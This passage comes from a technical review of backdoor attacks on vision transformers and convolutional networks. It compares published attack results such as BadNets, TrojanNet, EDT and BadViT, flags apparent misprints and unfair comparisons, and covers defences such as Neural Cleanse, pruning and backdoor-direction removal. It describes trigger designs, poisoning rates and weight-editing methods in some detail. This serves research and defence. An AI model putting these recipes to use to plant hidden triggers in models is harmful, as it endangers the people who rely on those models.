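The clean reference accuracy for reprogramming on ImageNet is also strangely low. An output layer on a frozen ViT reached only 55.02%, although the ViT's pretraining data, ImageNet-21k, already covers the ImageNet-1k categories. Fine-tuning the same kind of model gave 80.31%. The 25-point gap suggests that the output layer had not finished learning even the clean task, so this would be a poor test of how well a fully trained layer could learn a backdoor.

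### Training time

Guo and colleagues also measured how long each attack took to reach the ASR in their results:

| Attack on ViT | CIFAR-10 (hours) | GTSRB (hours) | ImageNet-1k (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 15.60 | 5.91 | not run |
| Fine-tuning | 10.90 | 2.38 | 19.47 |
| Reprogramming | 1.98 | 2.58 | 12.91 |
| TrojanNet | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EDT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers do not name the hardware, so these figures are useful only for comparisons within the table. Even within the table, the times depend on when the researchers stopped each run as well as on how much computation the method needs. ImageNet has almost 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but fine-tuning on it took less than twice as long. Per training image, fine-tuning took about 0.79 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.055 seconds on ImageNet. If processing an image once took equally long in both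 runs, the CIFAR-10 run made about 14 times as many passes through its data.

This difference may partly explain why fine-tuning lost 1.84 points on ImageNet. Fine-tuning, TrojanNet and EDT have the same clean reference of 80.31%, so it probably comes from a single clean model. If that model trained for longer than the poisoned one, some of the loss comes from shorter training, not the backdoor. A fair test would fine-tune a second copy on clean images for the same length of time.

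According to the paper's text, reprogramming is faster than BadNets and fine-tuning because it trains only the output layer, but on GTSRB it took 12 minutes longer than fine-tuning. Updating one layer takes less compute than updating the whole ViT, so the reprogramming run must have needed more updates, or the researchers let it run for longer.

TrojanNet took 0.69 hours, or about 41 minutes, on every dataset. An attacker needs to train TrojanNet's detector only once, so counting 41 minutes for each dataset overstates the time needed to attack several models. BadNets and fine-tuning need a new training run for every victim model.

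### The same attacks on a ResNet-50

In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat part of the comparison on a ResNet-50, without fine-tuning or reprogramming. The last column below is again the sum of clean accuracy and loss:

| Dataset | Attack on ResNet-50 | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Implied clean reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100 | 92.36 | 0.26 | 92.62 |
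| | TrojanNet | 100 | 92.61 | 0.00 | 92.61 |
| | EDT, grey trigger | 100 | 92.61 | 0.00 | 92.61 |
| | EDT, white trigger | 100 | 90.90 | 1.71 | 92.61 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 97.43 | 92.64 | 0.53 | 93.17 |
| | TrojanNet | 100 | 92.91 | 0.26 | 93.17 |
| | EDT, grey trigger | 100 | 93.15 | 0.00 | 93.15 |
| | EDT, white trigger | 100 | 90.52 | 2.63 | 93.15 |
| ImageNet-1k | BadNets | 98.61 | 78.51 | 0.03 | 78.54 |
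| | TrojanNet | 100 | 66.88 | 16.36 | 83.24 |
| | EDT, grey trigger | 100 | 80.14 | 0.00 | 80.14 |
| | EDT, white trigger | 100 | 78.95 | 1.19 | 80.14 |

The clean references agree to within 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On ImageNet, the methods use three different references, and TrojanNet's loss of 16.36 points, the result that stands out most, is measured against the highest.

A clean accuracy of 83.24% would be unusually high for this network. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.858%. PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* presents the higher score as a state-of-the-art result. The implied reference accuracy for TrojanNet is more than two percentage points above that, and Guo and colleagues' description doesn't explain where a model that accurate would have come from.

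A misprint is more likely. If TrojanNet's victim was the same model as EDT's, the loss should be

$$80.14 - 66.88 = 13.26$$

which differs from the printed 16.36 in two digits. If the victim was instead the model behind the BadNets result, the loss would be 11.66 points. The error could also be in the clean accuracy, so the correct figure is uncertain.

Even with the subtraction corrected, the loss would be very large and hard to reconcile with how TrojanNet works. TrojanNet can change a clean image's label only when its detector gives a false alarm, and Tang and colleagues found that the detector did not fire on 99.85% of random ImageNet patches. At that rate, false alarms could reduce accuracy by about 0.15 points at most. A loss of 13.26 points would mean that at least 6,630 of the 50,000 validation images went from correct to wrong labels.

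The choice of victim model shouldn't matter much either. The detector reads the image directly, so given the same pixels, it raises the same false alarms beside a ViT or a ResNet-50. Yet the reported accuracy loss on ImageNet was 0.77 points for the ViT and 16.36 for the ResNet-50. The architecture doesn't obviously explain this gap, because the ResNet-50 lost no accuracy to TrojanNet on CIFAR-10 and only 0.26 points on GTSRB. The researchers may have prepared the images incorrectly for the ImageNet ResNet-50, attached the detector incorrectly or evaluated different weights.

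Tang and colleagues' 93.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet probably counts the five best guesses, so their loss of only 0.1 points is probably not the direct contradiction it appears to be. Keras, another software library, lists the same 93.7% for Inception-v3 when counting five guesses, and 77.9% when counting only the first.

The five-guess measure doesn't count most false alarms as errors. Suppose the victim correctly ranks "tabby cat" first, and a false alarm then puts "teapot" above it. The first guess is now wrong, but the image still counts as correct because "tabby cat" is second. The small loss that Tang and colleagues report therefore doesn't rule out a larger one on first guesses. Their measurement of the detector's silence is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many guesses count. By that standard, even the ViT's loss of 0.77 points is about five times what it should have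 been, which suggests that Guo and colleagues' detector raised more false alarms than the original.

The BadNets result on ImageNet raises a different doubt. Guo and colleagues had too little computing time to train a ViT from scratch on this dataset, but they report a BadNets ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 78.51%, only 0.03 points (15 images) below its reference. The implied reference accuracy of 78.54% almost matches the 78.548% of a public model trained for 300 epochs, NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* (2022).

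The match may be a coincidence. But if the researchers started from a finished model like this one and trained it further on poisoned images, they used the method they call fine-tuning elsewhere. That would explain why the experiment was feasible and why the backdoored model was almost exactly as accurate as the clean one.

### Unequal triggers, data and access

Guo and colleagues do not state a poisoning rate for any baseline. They say that the baseline settings follow the original papers, but the inventors of BadNets used 10%, 33% and 50% in their digit experiments alone, so the rate used for BadNets in this comparison is unclear. A higher rate could have raised the ASR of BadNets on GTSRB or lowered its clean accuracy further on CIFAR-10.

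The triggers also differ. EDT uses a plain 32 × 32 pixel square, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image, while BadNets uses a grid-like pattern and TrojanNet uses its own preset patterns. The target label is partly unclear. The paper names "cat" throughout, but GTSRB contains only traffic signs, and ImageNet-1k has several cat breeds but no general cat class.

On CIFAR-10 the target is clear, but the ASR counts the cats. If they all kept their label, the 60.90% for reprogramming falls to 56.6% without them:

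$$\frac{60.90 - 10}{0.9} \approx 56.6$$

The paper also doesn't report how much the results vary over repeated runs. This matters more for BadNets and fine-tuning, which train a new model each time. TrojanNet and EDT leave the victim's weights unchanged, so measuring the model before and after the attack gives the exact drop in accuracy for that model and test set. Fine-tuning's drop of 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to eight images, and two training runs on clean data could easily differ by that much. BadNets' drop of 437 images is harder to attribute to this variation, although a ViT trained from scratch may also vary more between runs.

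The attackers also have different levels of access. TrojanNet is the only baseline designed for an attacker like EDT's, who has no training data but can add parts to the model, so it is EDT's closest competitor. BadNets and fine-tuning have the advantage of leaving the architecture unchanged, but none of the scores measure this.

Some further tests in the paper include only EDT. With two or three triggers on ImageNet, EDT kept an ASR of 100% and lost no clean accuracy on either the ViT or the two CLIP models. The researchers also fine-tuned a backdoored ViT on clean CIFAR-10 images, as a cautious user might. Updating the whole model reduced the ASR to 0%, but updating only the last three layers or using LoRA left it at 100%. Because the baselines didn't get the same tests, these results can't show that EDT handles multiple triggers or survives fine-tuning better than they do.

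As of October 2025, the paper's public record listed only two versions, which Guo and colleagues posted two days apart in October 2024, and it showed no later correction to the ResNet-50 figures. No one seems to have independently replicated the full comparison.

Later research also suggests that a data-free attack may not need an added component. *DF-LoGiT* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a small fraction of a ViT's existing weights, without any data or training. The attacker computes a trigger from the weights of one attention head, so that the head responds strongly to it. The edited head then encodes the trigger's presence in a single number, which the later layers carry forward unchanged. In the last layer, that number pushes the prediction towards the target label. The paper reports an ASR near 100% with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. A user who builds the ViT from trusted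 code and loads only the downloaded weights would leave out EDT's lookup table or TrojanNet's detector, but would still load this backdoor.

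## Convolutional networks and vision transformers under the same attack

Guo and colleagues attacked both a ViT and a ResNet-50, but the two networks probably differed in pretraining as well as architecture, so we can't tell from their scores what the architecture contributed. A fair test would use the same poisoned images and the same pretraining for two networks and change only the architecture. This is hard to arrange because vision transformers need a lot of data, so researchers usually start from pretrained weights. Standard versions also take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so researchers have to enlarge CIFAR-10 images to seven times their original width.

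### Four networks in one benchmark

The extended BackdoorBench study by Wu and colleagues covers 12 attacks and 16 defences at five poisoning rates, on four networks and four datasets. That makes 15,360 possible combinations, of which they report 11,492. Some of the others may be missing because some defences rely on batch normalisation layers, which not every network has.

Three of the networks are convolutional. PreAct-ResNet18 is a ResNet that normalises its signals before each convolution instead of after it. VGG19-BN is an older design, a plain stack of layers without shortcuts. ConvNeXt-tiny is a newer one that borrows ideas from transformers. The fourth network is the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Without an attack, their accuracies are:

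| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 (%) | VGG19-BN (%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 92.09 | 92.40 | 96.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97 | 66.48 | 73.46 | 84.59 |
| GTSRB | 98.11 | 98.01 | 97.60 | 98.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.81 | 44.94 | 66.11 | 76.98 |

The ViT, which leads with a score of 96.56%, almost certainly started from pretrained weights, since ordinary ViTs trained only on CIFAR-10 score about 80%. Any comparison between this ViT and the PreAct-ResNet18 may therefore mix the effects of architecture and pretraining.

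The benchmark does keep each attack's settings the same across networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) list the settings for an earlier version in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. BadNets stamps a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner, Blended mixes in a picture of Hello Kitty at 20% strength, and every poisoned image is labelled class 0. The researchers did not tune the attacks separately for each network because that would have taken too much computing time. They also argue that an attack's sensitivity to its settings is part of its performance.

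The extended study directly compares five attacks on the three convolutional networks, with 1% of the images poisoned, but leaves out the ViT and TrojanNN. Wu and colleagues chart the ASRs without printing the scores. BadNets, which uses a white square as its trigger, worked best on VGG19-BN, and Blended did about equally well on all three networks. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose subtler triggers vary slightly from image to image, generally did worst on VGG19-BN. The ranking of architectures by vulnerability therefore depends on the attack.

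To explain these results, the researchers measured how strongly each layer responds to the trigger. They took an even mix of clean and triggered images and found the $k$ images that activated each neuron most. For a layer $l$, the backdoor activation ratio is the highest share of triggered images among these:

$$\mathrm{BAR}_l = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{layer } l} \frac{\text{triggered images among neuron } i\text{'s top } k}{k}$$

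Networks with higher ratios across their layers also had higher ASRs. On VGG19-BN the ratio varied a lot between attacks and was sometimes low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in the other two networks amplify the trigger's signal. This explanation fits the three subtler attacks but not BadNets, which did best on VGG19-BN, the network without shortcuts. VGG19-BN also differs from the other two in other ways, so removing the shortcuts from a ResNet and repeating the attacks would test the explanation more directly.

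### How well the attacks work on BackdoorBench's ViT

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied the ViT-B/16 models that BackdoorBench offers for download. For CIFAR-10 they used six attacks, including BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Only 12 of these 18 models had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%. At the 1% poisoning rate, some models reached only about 40% to 70%.

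The next table averages the models that passed the 90% mark. The loss is the difference from Wu and colleagues' unattacked ViT:

| Dataset | Models | Average ASR (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 6.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 70.7 | 6.3 |

The ASRs are high partly because the averages exclude failed attacks. The averages also combine several attacks and poisoning rates, so they don't measure the accuracy loss from BadNets or any other single method. Still, the losses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are much larger than most in earlier sections, and they show that a pretrained ViT doesn't always keep its accuracy.

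### White squares and faint overlays

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison in *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023). They attacked two ResNets and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer. They started with official ImageNet weights for all four networks, then fine-tuned each for one epoch on ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned. The learning rate, image size and poison were the same for every network. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are also similar in size, with about 22 million and 26 million weights.

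The triggers were white squares of different sizes and a Hello Kitty picture that covered the whole image. The overlay had a strength of only 2% or 4% in the training images but 20% in the test images. Each cell gives the ASR as a percentage, followed by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 square in the top left corner | 91.53 / 1.21 | 94.08 / 2.95 | 96.29 / 1.20 | 96.30 / 0.56 |
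| 24 × 24 square in the same corner | 92.74 / 1.57 | 95.53 / 3.23 | 97.10 / 1.23 | 96.64 / 0.59 |
| 32 × 32 square in the same corner | 93.53 / 1.31 | 95.70 / 0.94 | 97.52 / 1.11 | 98.75 / 0.53 |
| 16 × 16 square, 8 pixels in from both edges | 92.43 / 0.72 | 94.58 / 2.88 | 91.07 / 4.40 | 94.04 / 1.39 |
| Overlay, 2% in training | 94.83 / 10.42 | 94.73 / 6.97 | 21.21 / 0.64 | 21.64 / 0.85 |
| Overlay, 4% in training | 99.22 / 2.80 | 99.89 / 3.31 | 91.48 / 0.24 | 94.81 / 0.40 |

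Yuan and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are more sensitive than convolutional networks to square triggers but more robust to overlays. The difference is small for squares in the corner, where DeiT-S's attack success rate was 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than ResNet-50's.

The gap looks much larger for overlays, with an ASR of about 21% on the transformers against 95% on the ResNets. But doubling the overlay's strength in training raised the transformers' ASR above 91%, so they could also learn an overlay if it was somewhat stronger. The ResNets learned even the faintest overlay but lost 10.42 and 6.97 points of clean accuracy, and neither outcome would suit an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

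The losses compare each backdoored network with the original download, not with a copy fine-tuned for one epoch on clean images. ResNet-50's loss fell from 2.95 points to 0.94 as the square grew from 16 to 32 pixels, and nothing in the attack obviously explains the drop. Differences of a point or two may therefore come from the training run.

The 10% poisoning rate also meant a very large number of poisoned images, about 128,000 on ImageNet. Almost any network can learn a white-square trigger from that many. Differences between architectures might be clearer with a few hundred poisoned images, where an attack can still fail.

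### Patch boundaries

DeiT cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A 16-pixel square trigger in the corner covers exactly one patch, but after a shift of 8 pixels down and to the right, it covers a quarter of each of four patches. This shift lowered the ASR by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 on DeiT-S but raised it by 0.9 and 0.5 points on the two ResNets. The ResNets have no patch grid, so they act as a control, because their ASRs should also have fallen if the new position were simply a worse place for a trigger.

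This is the best evidence that part of the difference comes from the architecture, but it rests on only two positions of the square. If patch boundaries are the cause, moving the square by a whole patch, so that it again covers exactly one, should restore the transformers' ASR.

Patch boundaries also complicate attacks on small images. If BackdoorBench's white 3 × 3 square sits in the bottom right corner of a CIFAR-10 image, enlarging the image to 224 × 224 pixels makes the square 21 × 21. It then covers the whole corner patch and strips of the neighbouring ones. If the attacker had left a margin of one original pixel, the enlarged square would cover at most 144 of any patch's 256 pixels, or 56%. The change in position would make almost no difference to a ResNet that processes the image at its original size.

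Without enlargement, a 32 × 32 image would contain four 16 × 16 patches, and the 3 × 3 trigger square would occupy 3.5% of one of them. A ViT that reads enlarged images and a ResNet that reads the originals therefore don't receive the same trigger, even if the files on disk are identical. To separate the effect of architecture from that of enlargement, an experimenter could enlarge the images for both networks, or stamp the trigger after enlargement at a chosen position on the patch grid.

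### Trigger position in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can depend on the trigger's position too. Wu and colleagues trained BadNets models with the square trigger in one position and tested them with it in another. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the trigger in the top left corner also worked in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This same-row pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

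The researchers link the effect to distance, because neurons responded less to triggers further from the original position. Distance can't explain the preference for the same row, though, since the top right and bottom left corners are equally far from the top left. A more likely cause is random left-right flipping, a common way to vary training images. Flipping moves a trigger from one top corner to the other, but never to the bottom. If the CIFAR-100 runs didn't use flips, that would explain why the effect disappeared there.

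Random cropping can matter even more. A common setting adds a 4-pixel border around a CIFAR-10 image and then cuts out a 32 × 32 piece at random, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible cuts. A 3 × 3 trigger stamped in the corner before cropping stays whole in 25 of them (31%) and disappears completely in 32 (40%). Most of a full-image overlay survives every cut. Wu and colleagues suspect that such alterations are why BadNets sometimes learns its trigger slowly. An experimenter who crops images for one architecture but not for another could easily mistake the effect of cropping for a difference between the architectures.

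### Attention to one patch

Yuan and colleagues use attention to explain the transformers' sensitivity to aligned squares. They plotted how much attention each patch received, averaged over all layers of DeiT-T. A square that covered a whole patch noticeably increased the attention to that patch, while overlays and misaligned squares hardly changed the pattern.

They tested the idea by designing a trigger to attract as much attention as possible. If $a^l_{k,j}$ is the attention that patch $k$ receives from patch $j$ in layer $l$, and there are $K$ patches, the average for patch $k$ is

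$$A^l_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a^l_{k,j}$$

BadViT first adjusts the pixels of one patch, the trigger, so that the average attention it receives is large in every layer. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches, so each would get about 0.5% of the attention if it were spread evenly. The model's weights don't change at this stage. The attacker then fine-tunes the model for one epoch on images poisoned with the finished trigger.

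BadViT reached an ASR of 100% on three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, another family of vision transformers. Clean accuracy rose by 0.21 points on DeiT-T and fell by up to 1.48 points on the others. Before the poisoned fine-tuning, the same trigger produced the target label on at most 0.02% of images. The network therefore has to learn the link between the trigger and the target label from the poisoned data, because attracting attention is not enough to control the label.

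On DeiT-S, replacing the white square with the optimised patch raised the ASR from 96.30% to 100%. This is consistent with the attention explanation, but the optimised patch is also a colourful mosaic, which is rare in photographs, whereas white areas are common. A random mosaic of the same size would be a better control than a white square, because it would be just as unusual but not optimised to attract attention.

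DeiT's weak response to the 2% overlay might come from its original training rather than from attention. That training used Mixup, which blends pairs of images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, so the network learned to give little weight to a faint second image. Attacking a ResNet pretrained with Mixup would test this explanation.

### Vision Mamba, a network without attention

Vision Mamba is a newer design that divides the image into patches as a ViT does, but reads them one after another. It keeps a running summary $h_i$, which it updates with each new patch $x_i$:

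$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

$A_i$ controls how much of the old summary remains. *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) argues that this makes the network resistant to triggers in a single patch, because later patches gradually dilute their effect. If $A_i$ were 0.95 at every step, the summary would retain 0.6% of a patch's contribution after 100 more patches. A trigger spread over the whole image would enter the summary again at every step.

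The argument has limits because $A_i$ depends on the image and because training could lead the network to preserve the trigger. Vision Mamba also reads the patches in both directions, so a patch near the start of one pass is near the end of the other.

Wu and Zhang built an attack with a spread-out trigger, fitted to the frequencies that affect each network most. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 99.98% on a ResNet-18, 99.79% on Vision Mamba and 99.54% on VMamba, a related design. On MambaOut, which removes the running summary, it was 98.03%. The attacker controls the training and fits a new trigger to each network. The results show that an attacker with this much control can overcome most of the differences between architectures, but not that the architectures are equally vulnerable to the same poison.

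MambaOut could provide a good test of the dilution argument. If the running summary weakens single-patch triggers, the same white square should work better on MambaOut than on Vision Mamba. Wu and Zhang's figures for older attacks can't settle this. For one of those attacks, they list a clean accuracy of 94.00% for a backdoored ResNet-18 on their ImageNet subset, but 78.51% for the unattacked network, so the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same test.

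### Pretraining, data size and training settings

The simplest way to measure the effect of pretraining is to vary it while keeping the architecture fixed. Guo and colleagues' two poisoned ViTs for CIFAR-10 allow a rough version of this test. Pretraining greatly improved clean accuracy but hardly changed the attack success rate.

To separate pretraining from architecture, an experimenter would need four models: a convolutional network and a ViT, each trained once from scratch and once from weights pretrained on the same data. The effect of architecture is then

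$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ViT}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{convolutional}}$$

calculated separately for the two pretrained models and the two trained from scratch. If the two differences disagree, the effect of architecture depends on pretraining, and a single number can't describe it. The same calculation works for clean accuracy loss, provided that each backdoored model has its own clean reference.

Dataset size also matters, because the same poisoning rate produces more poisoned images in a larger dataset. A rate of 1% means 500 images on CIFAR-10 but about 12,800 on ImageNet. At the same rate, a ViT trained on ImageNet would therefore see about 26 times as many poisoned images as a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and a difference in ASR could come from that gap as much as from the network.

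Identical training settings don't guarantee a fair comparison either. A learning rate that suits a ResNet may be wrong for a transformer, and one epoch may be enough for one trigger but not another. When Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned their own transformers on Tiny ImageNet, they used 5 epochs for BadNets but 20 for WaNet to get high enough ASRs. If they had stopped both after 5, transformers might have seemed resistant to WaNet. Recording the ASR throughout training would show whether an architecture prevents an attack or only slows it down.

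### Triggers designed on another network

An attacker who poisons a public dataset may not know which architecture the victim will train. This matters little for a white square trigger, which is designed without reference to any network, but an optimised trigger might work only on networks like the one used to design it.

In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed triggers for an attacker in this position. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gets its own faint noise pattern, so the attacker can choose any label. The attacker optimises the patterns against a public ResNet-18 so that they push images towards their target classes even before any poisoning. A generator network links similar classes, which is meant to let the poisoned images for one class help the attack on others.

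As with the output layer in reprogramming, the attack works best when each pattern shifts the network's features in a direction that favours its target over nearly every other class. Lin and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, which is about 2,050 images, or roughly two per target class.

The main victim model was also a ResNet-18, so the trigger had the advantage of a matching architecture. A ViT computes different features, and a pattern that shifts a ResNet's features consistently may shift a ViT's only slightly or in varying directions. The ViT can still learn to detect the pattern from poisoned training data, but it will probably need more examples. The number of poisoned images that each architecture needs to reach the same ASR would therefore measure transfer better than a single ASR. Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned ViT would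 show how much of its success comes from acting as an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

The low-frequency attack in BackdoorBench, whose trigger is a smoothed universal adversarial perturbation, may be an example of poor transfer. Karayalçin and colleagues left it out of their study because its ASR was below 5% on every available ViT. The perturbation may not suit the ViT, or the trigger may be too faint to learn.

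### A backdoor direction inside a ViT

Karayalçin and colleagues wanted to know how a ViT represents a trigger internally. A ViT passes a list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer, along with one for an extra "class token", which collects information from the patches and determines the final label. The researchers ran pairs of clean and triggered images through the model and averaged the difference at each layer $l$:

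$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x^l_{i,\text{triggered}} - x^l_{i,\text{clean}}\big)$$

They call $r^l$ the backdoor direction. If it really represents the trigger, adding it to a clean image's activations should produce the target label, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should bring back the true one. The researchers also removed the direction from the model's weights. With $\hat{r}$ as the direction from the most representative layer, scaled to length 1, each affected weight matrix becomes

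$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

so that these weights can no longer write anything along $\hat{r}$. All figures below are averages in per cent, for the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%:

| Dataset | Original ASR | Clean images given the target label after adding the direction | Triggered images given their true label after subtracting it | ASR after removing it from the weights | Clean accuracy before / after removal |
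|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 39.5 | 15.9 | 78.6 / 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 99.5 | 51.9 | 1.3 | 70.7 / 70.4 |

Removing the direction brought the ASR below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points on average. This is strong evidence that the direction helps cause the wrong label. The method requires images with the real trigger.

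The position of the trigger affected which layers the direction worked in. For fixed triggers, such as those of BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers. A fixed square changes the same patches in every image, so adding the average change in an early layer is almost the same as stamping the square on the image. Triggers that vary between images, such as WaNet's, have no constant early change to add, and the method did not reach the original ASR for them in the early layers.

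The class token is more informative because it doesn't contain any part of the image at first. Changing only that token had little effect in early layers, but the ASR rose sharply over the next two or three. With SSBA, the rise came around the fifth or sixth of the ViT's 12 layers on all three datasets. These are probably the layers where attention carries the trigger's signal from the patches to the class token, which determines the label.

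The researchers found similar patterns in DeiT-S and Swin-S. Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average of its patch tokens instead. With BadNets, the change to all tokens again worked from the first layers, while the change to the class token, or to the average in Swin-S, worked only in the last few.

Convolutional networks may also have a backdoor direction. Iwahana and colleagues measured a similar average in a ResNet, the trigger-activated change, which is calculated for one neuron at a time. To find out whether a ViT stores a trigger differently from a convolutional network, researchers would have to poison both with the same images, remove the corresponding direction from each, and compare how much of the backdoor remains.

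## What defences detect and remove

A defence works only if it examines or changes the part of the system that contains the backdoor. A user who replaces a model's output layer, for example, removes nothing from the layers before it. The baselines put their backdoors in different places, so they call for different defences:

| Baseline | Where the backdoor sits | Defences that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
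| BadNets | Any of the model's weights | Trigger reconstruction, repair of the whole model, screening of images |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | The layers the attacker trained | The same, provided that the repair covers those layers |
| TrojanNN | The layers after the chosen neuron | The same, including repairs limited to later layers |
| TrojanNet | A separate branch beside the model | Comparison of the architecture with the declared one |
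| Reprogramming | An output layer or prompt around a frozen model | Replacement of that part, or tests of the complete system |

Wu and colleagues' benchmark includes 32 defences. Five look for poisoned images before training, three act during training, 18 check or repair a finished model, and six screen images while the model is in use. Someone who downloads a finished model rarely has its training data, so they must rely on repair and screening.

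### Reconstructing the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a trigger without knowing whether one exists. For each class $k$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, k\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines how much of each pixel to replace, and $\delta$ contains the replacement colours. The last term penalises large masks. Making a clean model label every image "cat" usually takes a large patch. In a backdoored model, the real trigger or something similar is enough for the target class, which therefore needs a much smaller patch than the others.

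An anomaly index measures how unusual a class's mask size is. It divides the size's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. If the median is 100 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 10, a class with a 9-pixel mask has an index of about 6.1, above the usual threshold of 2.

Tang and colleagues used this threshold on traffic sign classifiers. Neural Cleanse flagged both the BadNets and the TrojanNN models, as did NeuronInspect, which examines how strongly each pixel influences the output. Neural Cleanse didn't recover the triggers exactly, but its patches for the target class were far smaller than those for clean classes.

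Iwahana and colleagues apply the same idea to the features just before the output layer. They look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that pushes every clean image into class $k$ when added to its features $\phi(x_i)$:

$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(\phi(x_i)+s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

On CIFAR-10, the length of the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations below average for BadNets and 2.50 below for "Trojan", a simplified version of TrojanNN made by the researchers. The most extreme class in a clean model was 1.48 standard deviations below. But a clean Tiny ImageNet model had a class 2.45 below, probably because one of 200 classes is more likely to be an outlier than one of ten, so the researchers raised the threshold from 2 to 3.5 for that dataset. A defender with one suspicious model and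 no clean copy would have to guess the right threshold.

### Pruning and fine-tuning on clean data

The owner of a model flagged as suspicious may still want to use it. The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean images. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that they serve the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest.

Newer defences repair the model in other ways. ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to adversarial noise. RNP makes the model unlearn clean images, then relearn them, to expose the backdoor's neurons. FT-SAM fine-tunes with an optimiser that favours weights for which small shifts barely change the loss. SAU finds adversarial examples that fool the backdoored and the repaired model in the same way, and trains the repaired model to resist them. Iwahana and colleagues add the suspected target's vector $s_k$ to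 the features of clean images and train the model to still give the correct labels.

They tested nine repairs, each with clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. The table shows six of them on an 18-layer ResNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in per cent:

| Repair | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | BadNets, GTSRB | BadNets, Tiny ImageNet | "Trojan", CIFAR-10 | "Trojan", GTSRB | "Trojan", Tiny ImageNet |
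|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.81 / 100 | 95.08 / 100 | 61.98 / 99.97 | 94.00 / 100 | 94.39 / 100 | 61.58 / 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.68 / 100 | 95.31 / 100 | 58.26 / 99.94 | 93.47 / 2.11 | 94.81 / 99.99 | 58.07 / 99.12 |
| ANP | 87.89 / 2.67 | 89.53 / 100 | 43.78 / 91.76 | 88.98 / 100 | 87.00 / 99.82 | 36.96 / 100 |
| RNP | 93.17 / 6.90 | 80.69 / 2.96 | 61.19 / 0.09 | 93.97 / 99.93 | 85.92 / 0.00 | 59.85 / 0.00 |
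| FT-SAM | 92.85 / 2.78 | 95.15 / 100 | 52.96 / 0.23 | 92.88 / 2.06 | 94.25 / 43.53 | 52.29 / 0.26 |
| SAU | 85.84 / 1.29 | 94.37 / 0.00 | 52.95 / 0.54 | 90.65 / 1.71 | 92.26 / 0.09 | 52.07 / 0.35 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.03 / 10.88 | 94.27 / 6.78 | 56.33 / 0.00 | 92.01 / 0.98 | 93.40 / 0.49 | 56.71 / 0.01 |

Only SAU and the researchers' own method brought the ASR to 11% or less in all six tests. Both reduced accuracy, by up to 9.5 points for SAU and 5.7 for the new method. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, an ASR of 10.88% remained, so the backdoor still worked on about one image in nine. The count must exclude images of the target class, which would set a floor of 10%, because three other repairs scored below 3% on the same test.

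On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning removed "Trojan" almost completely but had no effect on BadNets, although both attacks use a sunflower as the trigger and had the same ASR and almost the same accuracy beforehand. Each test has only one figure, so the difference could be due to the sunflower's transparent background or to chance in one training run.

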